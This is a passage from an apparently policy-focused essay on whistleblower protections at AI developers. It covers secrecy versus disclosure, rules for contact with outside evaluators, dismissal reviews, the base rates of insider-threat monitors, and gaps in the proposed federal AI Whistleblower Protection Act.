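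The protections for contractors' employees have a further weakness. The Defence Department law forbids a company to punish an employee at an official's request, unless the request was an order that the official had authority to give and the company had to obey. An agency can also end an employee's access to a project, and the developer may then have no other job for someone whose skills it needed only for that project. Federal law forbids taking away a clearance in retaliation for a protected report, but the employee has to pursue the claim inside the executive branch.

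### When the official channel is the source of pressure

Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, cooperated with a Defence Department inspector general's inquiry into a wasteful data-analysis programme. He later gave a journalist information that he said was unclassified. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 but dropped all ten felony charges in 2011, when he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour. John Crane, a former official in the inspector general's office, has alleged that colleagues there helped the Justice Department identify people who had complained about the programme.

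Inspectors general also depend on the president they may need to investigate. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defence Department's. A judge ruled in September that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate the inspectors. The Trump administration maintains that the president may remove inspectors general at will.

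A complaint can stall when it concerns the person who controls its delivery. In May 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, but it reached congressional leaders only in February 2026. The acting inspector general had found one allegation not credible and could not reach a conclusion on another. The employee still had a right to take the complaint to Congress, but needed security instructions from Gabbard's office. Gabbard called the complaint baseless and said nobody had told her until December that she had to provide the instructions.

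The engineer would do better to choose a recipient who does not answer to the accused official. On a defence project, that might be an authorised member of Congress or the Justice Department. She has fewer choices on an intelligence project, but one lawful step is to make sure the committees know a complaint exists, without describing anything classified in it.

In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, on legal advice that it did not qualify as an urgent concern. That September, the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, without disclosing its contents. The administration released it later that month under pressure from Congress. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April, saying that he had lost confidence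 in him.

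## Writing rules that protect both people and secrets

Many of the disputes described so far arose because no contract, policy or statute clearly stated what employees could disclose and to whom. Employers and lawmakers can write clearer rules, but first they have to decide which secrets deserve protection, and from whom.

### The case for strict secrecy

People do steal from AI developers. Ding took Google's files, and prosecutors say Alfozan recorded dozens of OpenAI meetings. LawAI points out that a company has less reason to invest in research if competitors will soon have the results. It adds that a badly drafted whistleblower law could make theft easy. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a rival's employee, collect the rival's secrets and claim the disclosures were protected whistleblowing.

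Leaks can also make AI more dangerous. A report that a model can help someone build a weapon may reveal enough about the tests for a reader to repeat them. Other leaks can spread a design that nobody should use. After The Information described how OpenAI's Astra worked, the company's chief scientist worried publicly about an industry-wide race to build models that people cannot monitor, according to the Hindustan Times. People who want AI development to slow down also have a reason to keep methods secret, since a published shortcut helps every developer move faster.

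Secrecy also supports trust inside teams, an argument OpenAI's Joshua Achiam made against the "Right to Warn" letter. When OpenAI defended the October dismissals, it said it could not do its work without "a high degree of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. A company that suffers leaks may also restrict more projects to small groups, leaving fewer employees able to notice a danger.

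### The case for wide protection

Outsiders often can't see the danger. Senator Chris Coons, who supports the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, said he had long been concerned that technology companies know much more about the harms of their products than regulators, researchers and the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

Governments depend on insiders even in industries with strict disclosure rules. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025. Whistleblowers' tips led to around 70 per cent of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases from 1987 to 2023, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. The law firm represents whistleblowers and wants Congress to pass the bill, but it based the figure on Justice Department statistics. A dangerous result in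 a test of an unreleased model may leave no trace outside the company, whereas fraud usually leaves some, such as invoices and bank transfers.

Internal channels can also fail because the people who run them answer to the managers the report criticises. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI's personnel department warned him for giving board members a memo about poor security. If the law protected only internal reports, an employee in his position would have no protection for reporting the problem outside the company.

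The public also cannot wait for lawmakers to ban each danger. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had ruled against it, other services were using slightly different technology, and they won their early cases. The Supreme Court did not reverse those decisions until 2005, six years after Napster was founded. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time.

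### Where secrecy and disclosure conflict

Many warnings, such as the engineer's about the network proxy, don't require disclosing secrets. Warning people without disclosing a secret is harder when the secret is itself the danger, as with a new architecture that hides a model's reasoning.

The problem also arises when people need secret evidence to judge whether a warning is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They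 still have to trust METR's reading of the evidence, which METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

In both situations, the harm depends mainly on who receives the information. A company probably loses little if an employee describes an architecture to an agency with secure computers, but if a newspaper prints the same description, every rival has it. A sensible rule would therefore limit the details to a few recipients and let many more hear the conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for giving METR access. Some safety information could help malicious actors or has commercial value, so Anthropic shows it to evaluators and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

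This compromise depends on the recipients being independent and secure. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Government agencies can lose secrets too. In 2017, the SEC disclosed that hackers had broken into its filing system in 2016.

### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October asked the company in a letter to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

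A useful policy would list the approved evaluators, the subjects staff may discuss with them and the apps staff may use, and specify whether messages may be set to disappear. It would also name someone who must answer questions about unclear cases within, say, two working days, and forbid punishing anyone for following the answer.

Under such a policy, Korbak would have known before he sent his first Signal message whether OpenAI allowed it. If he had still broken the rule, OpenAI could have cited it. OpenAI says it is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and a written rule would help both sides tell a mistake from a deliberate breach. Such a rule would not have settled Wang's case, which concerned an executive's email.

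A company can also use such rules to prevent useful conversations, as OpenAI's November terms for Apollo may do. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating for slightly better access, although Altman had already promised them access like an employee's, as Mowshowitz records. Detailed rules also go out of date, and a cautious employee may say nothing about a new project that is missing from the list.

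### Who investigates and who reviews

A security team should not take instructions from managers a suspected leaker has criticised. The company could give the team a narrow written question, such as who sent a particular document to a reporter, and have it report to a committee of the board. Those managers would not choose the suspects or see what investigators found on the suspects' phones.

Aschenbrenner says investigators asked about his team's loyalty. Under separate supervision, they would have had to explain to directors what that had to do with a leaked document.

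Separation is hard to maintain because investigators need research managers to tell them which details are secret. An expert from another team could advise them instead, unless the project is so restricted that nobody else knows enough about it. Directors may also depend on the criticised executive for information.

The next safeguard is an independent review before the company dismisses anyone who has raised a concern. The reviewer would ask how the company had treated colleagues who did what the employee is being dismissed for but had not raised a concern. Debevoise advises employers to consider consulting a lawyer before taking adverse action against someone who has raised a concern, including cutting off their access to company systems.

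Before OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, a reviewer could have checked the order of events and how the company had treated other executives. The review might have supported the dismissal, which would have given OpenAI better evidence than a denial.

An outside law firm that hopes for more work from the company may be reluctant to say the company is wrong. Debevoise also notes that hiring outside counsel can strengthen the company's claim that an investigation is legally privileged, which may keep the dismissed employee from seeing the findings. A board committee could choose the reviewer and agree in advance to give the employee a summary.

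The strongest objection to a review is that it causes delay. A company can't let a suspected thief keep downloading files during a three-week review, but it can suspend the person's access immediately and continue their pay and vesting until the review ends. A short deadline for the review would limit the delay and discourage employees from raising a concern only because they expect to lose their jobs for poor work.

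### Written grounds and a record of outcomes

Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing when it dismissed him, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI's 2024 dismissals were also hard to assess from outside. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov were accused of leaking.

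A dismissal letter should name the act, its date and the rule it broke. Korbak could have compared such a letter with his own messages and answered it. If OpenAI had been unable to write one, the reviewer would have had reason to stop the dismissal.

Employers have reasons to avoid such letters. The details may be secret, and if the company later gives a different reason in court, the letter becomes evidence of pretext. A specific reason can also look bad. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act he was fired for, and Mowshowitz thinks this made the company look worse.

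Secrecy is the easiest of these problems to solve, because a letter can identify a document by title and date without describing its contents. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and a letter addressed only to the employee would be consistent with that. But if a company writes only "breach of trust", the employee can't learn from the letter what they allegedly did.

A log of concerns would help people who still work at the company. In Transformer, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, calls for "Level 2 transparency", in which developers publish how often staff use internal channels and how the company resolved each report. AIWI says xAI ignored its safety team's warning. A log would have recorded who received that warning, when, and what they decided, so a director could have asked about it.

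Published numbers are easy to misread. A fall in reports could mean that the company has fewer problems or that its staff are more afraid to report them. The company can mark a complaint "resolved" without changing anything. If the log shows one report from a team of six, colleagues may guess who made it. The company could reduce these problems by publishing only yearly totals and letting an outside evaluator read a sample of closed cases.

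### What a monitor's flag is worth

Companies that fear theft often use software to monitor for suspicious behaviour. Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff, two of whom are hostile insiders. The software flags 90 per cent of hostile insiders and 1 per cent of everyone else. All figures in this example are invented.

On average, the monitor flags 1.8 hostile insiders (90 per cent of 2) and about 50 innocent people (1 per cent of 4,998). The chance that a flagged person is hostile is therefore 1.8 ÷ 51.8, or about 3.5 per cent. Although the monitor is fairly accurate, most of the people it flags are innocent because innocent employees far outnumber hostile ones.

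| Assumption changed | Innocent people flagged | Hostile insiders flagged | Chance that a flagged person is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Wrong flags fall to 0.1 per cent | 5 | 1.8 | 26% |
| 20 hostile insiders instead of 2 | 50 | 18 | 27% |
| Flagged people must also fail a second, independent check with the same error rates | 0.5 | 1.6 | 76% |

A second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the monitor flags large downloads and the second check counts downloaded files, the same innocent people will fail both. An interview also won't add much if the interviewer already believes the flag is correct.

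Whistleblowers are especially likely to set off a monitor. Suppose 20 of the innocent employees are collecting evidence of a danger for a regulator, and the monitor flags half of them because they open unusual files and write to outside addresses. Whistleblowers would then be 0.4 per cent of the staff but about 16 per cent of the people flagged. If the company dismissed everyone flagged, it would dismiss whistleblowers at 50 times the rate of other innocent employees, even if nobody intended to punish reporting.

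The security team could answer that even a 3.5 per cent chance is too high when a theft might cost $1 billion. The expected loss is then about $35 million per flagged person, which easily justifies blocking large transfers for a day while someone checks whether the employee needed the files. But it does not justify dismissing anyone on the flag alone, because the block already prevents most of the loss. Dismissing all 52 would put about 50 innocent people out of work, and there would still be a 19 per cent chance that the monitor had missed at least one of the two hostile insiders.

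### What the law should let people report

Lawmakers must decide whether to protect only reports of illegal conduct or also reports of danger, as LawAI and AIWI want. Protecting only reports of illegal conduct makes it clearer to employers which reports they must not punish.

The best objection to protecting people who report danger is that someone could describe almost any launch of a powerful model as dangerous. Transformer accepts that executives are right to fear rules that make their companies unmanageable. The words "substantial and specific danger" limit this problem, because a general dislike of the launch doesn't qualify.

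Even this wording may miss unfamiliar risks. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer that a public-health test might not clearly cover the risk that AI becomes very good at persuading people.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete S. 1792's requirement that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. They argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a set of proposed amendments from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, that employees would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. But the requirement gives a company a chance to fix the problem before an agency gets involved. New York's rule that employees must go to their employer first does this better, because employees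 know what they have to do to be protected.

Lawmakers must also decide how serious a danger must be before the law protects someone who reports it. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to California's SB 53, partly because the bill covers a wider range of disclosures. A high threshold, such as California's 50 deaths or serious injuries, spares agencies from minor complaints. But an employee who finds a flaw usually can't tell whether it would hurt 5 people or 500, and the agency is better placed to find out. Lawmakers could set a low threshold for confidential reports and a higher one for publication, because publication reveals more to rivals and attackers.

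### Who should receive reports

LawAI recommends a government office or hotline for AI risks, run by an agency experienced in handling sensitive AI security information. It suggests that, if companies fear for their trade secrets, the law could protect reports of danger only when they go to that office. This would largely prevent the poaching problem, because a rival could not use the law to obtain secrets.

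A single office for receiving reports can fail or come under political pressure. The government buys AI from the companies it would investigate, and officials may not welcome a report that embarrasses an important supplier. Letting employees also report to authorised members of Congress would give them an alternative, but it would create more places where secrets could leak.

Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who go public if an earlier report produced no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. Classified information would still be excluded. Protection for going directly to the public would be new in the United States only for private employees, though Gitau and colleagues call it unprecedented. The law for federal employees can already protect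 disclosures to a newspaper, as it did for the chief of the Park Police.

An employee who wrongly thinks an agency is ignoring a report could do lasting harm by publishing a technical method, because nobody can take it back. The proposal would be safer if it did not protect the disclosure of technical details that help someone build or attack a model. An employee would still be protected for telling a newspaper that a model had escaped, but not for explaining how.

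### Contractors, former staff and evaluators

S. 1792 covers former staff, who can describe what they saw without risking their current job, and contractors, who do some of the same work as employees.

The bill offers less protection to an outside evaluator who loses her access after discovering that a developer reported only its favourable test results. Sayidali and colleagues point out that developers can also suspend the accounts of invited red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

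Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who gets non-public access from a developer under a written agreement, and letting them sue in federal court. The best objection is that most developers can choose whether to give evaluators access, and some would allow fewer partnerships if ending one could lead to a lawsuit. Congress could require outside evaluations or limit the remedy to restoring access for the rest of the agreed period.

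### Rewards

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. This can compensate people for damage to their careers, and the SEC's totals suggest that the rewards attract useful information. But they are unreliable as income. The SEC awarded $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall that Debevoise links partly to closer scrutiny of claims.

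The SEC's model doesn't suit AI dangers well, because a danger that breaks no law produces no fine to share. The fines that do exist are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and a 30 per cent share of that would be $300,000, less than the $800,000 in unvested units that the engineer in the earlier example would lose.

Rewards may also encourage people to go to the government before they tell the company. Debevoise makes this criticism of a Justice Department programme that pays only for information the department does not already have. Delay in telling the company could be dangerous at an AI developer, where a manager can cancel a test the same day. The SEC partly avoids the problem. If people report internally first and then go to the SEC within 120 days, it uses the date of their internal report for their award claim.

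### Void clauses

A law can prevent contracts from waiving an employee's right to report, but LawAI warns that the wording matters. An early draft of SB 53 banned any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevented reporting, which might not have covered an individual confidentiality agreement. The final law also mentions contracts.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad confidentiality agreements discourage reporting because employees don't know the terms are unenforceable, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Sayidali's and Gitau's groups therefore want Congress to make it illegal to impose such terms, as the SEC's rule already does for terms that restrict reports of securities violations.

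The proposed text would also forbid employers to "discourage" protected reports. A manager who says "please come to me first" might break that rule, even though this is often good advice. Congress could avoid this by instead banning threats and contract terms that restrict such reports, and by publishing a standard sentence that employers can add to their agreements to comply.

### Other gaps in the federal bill

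| Gap | Proposal by Gitau and colleagues | Best objection |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that a developer broke a state AI law | Protect them under federal law | Each new state law would widen a federal right to sue |
| Helping a colleague report, or refusing an unlawful order | Protect both | A refusal can stop work before anyone has checked whether the order was unlawful |
| Equity | Include it in double back pay | Courts would have to value, and then double, shares that may have no market price |
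| Proof | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report | Someone who expects dismissal could report first to gain the presumption |
| Visas | Permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continues | A dispute over immigration could cost the bill votes |
| Waiting for a ruling | Court orders that keep people in their jobs while the case continues | The company might have to give secrets to someone it suspects of theft |
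| Fines | Up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue per violation | A company that used one bad clause in 148 contracts could face fines above its annual revenue |
| Prison | Up to one year for deliberate retaliation; up to five if the report concerned a serious danger | Managers may be afraid to dismiss anyone who has ever reported something |

Some of these objections have simple answers. A court order could require the company to keep paying an employee without restoring access to secret files. An employer could rebut the 90-day presumption by showing that it had begun the dismissal before the report. The fine could have a yearly limit.

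Equity deserves priority because it makes up a large share of AI staff's pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Back pay without equity would therefore omit roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Sayidali and colleagues also want the bill to state expressly that taking back equity can be retaliation. The bill would also need to mention exclusion from share sales.

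### A checklist for judging a company's policy

The table applies eight questions to OpenAI's whistleblowing policy, published in October 2024, using Transformer's review and OpenAI's statements. The answers on evaluators and written reasons are based on events in late 2026.

| Question | OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Can outsiders read the policy? | Yes |
| Can staff report anonymously? | Yes, through a hotline |
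| Does it respect the right to go to any government agency? | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| Do reports go to someone who does not also defend the company? | No, they go through the legal team |
| Does it say exactly how the company protects people who report? | No, it is general and gives little detail |
| Has the company promised to publish the number of reports and their outcomes? | No |
| Can staff speak to outside evaluators without telling the company? | Only approved staff, under Apollo's terms |
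| Does the company give dismissed staff specific written reasons? | The three researchers say it gave them none |

The legal team's double role is the most serious of these weaknesses. OpenAI could fix it without revealing any trade secret by sending reports about senior managers to a board committee with its own lawyer.
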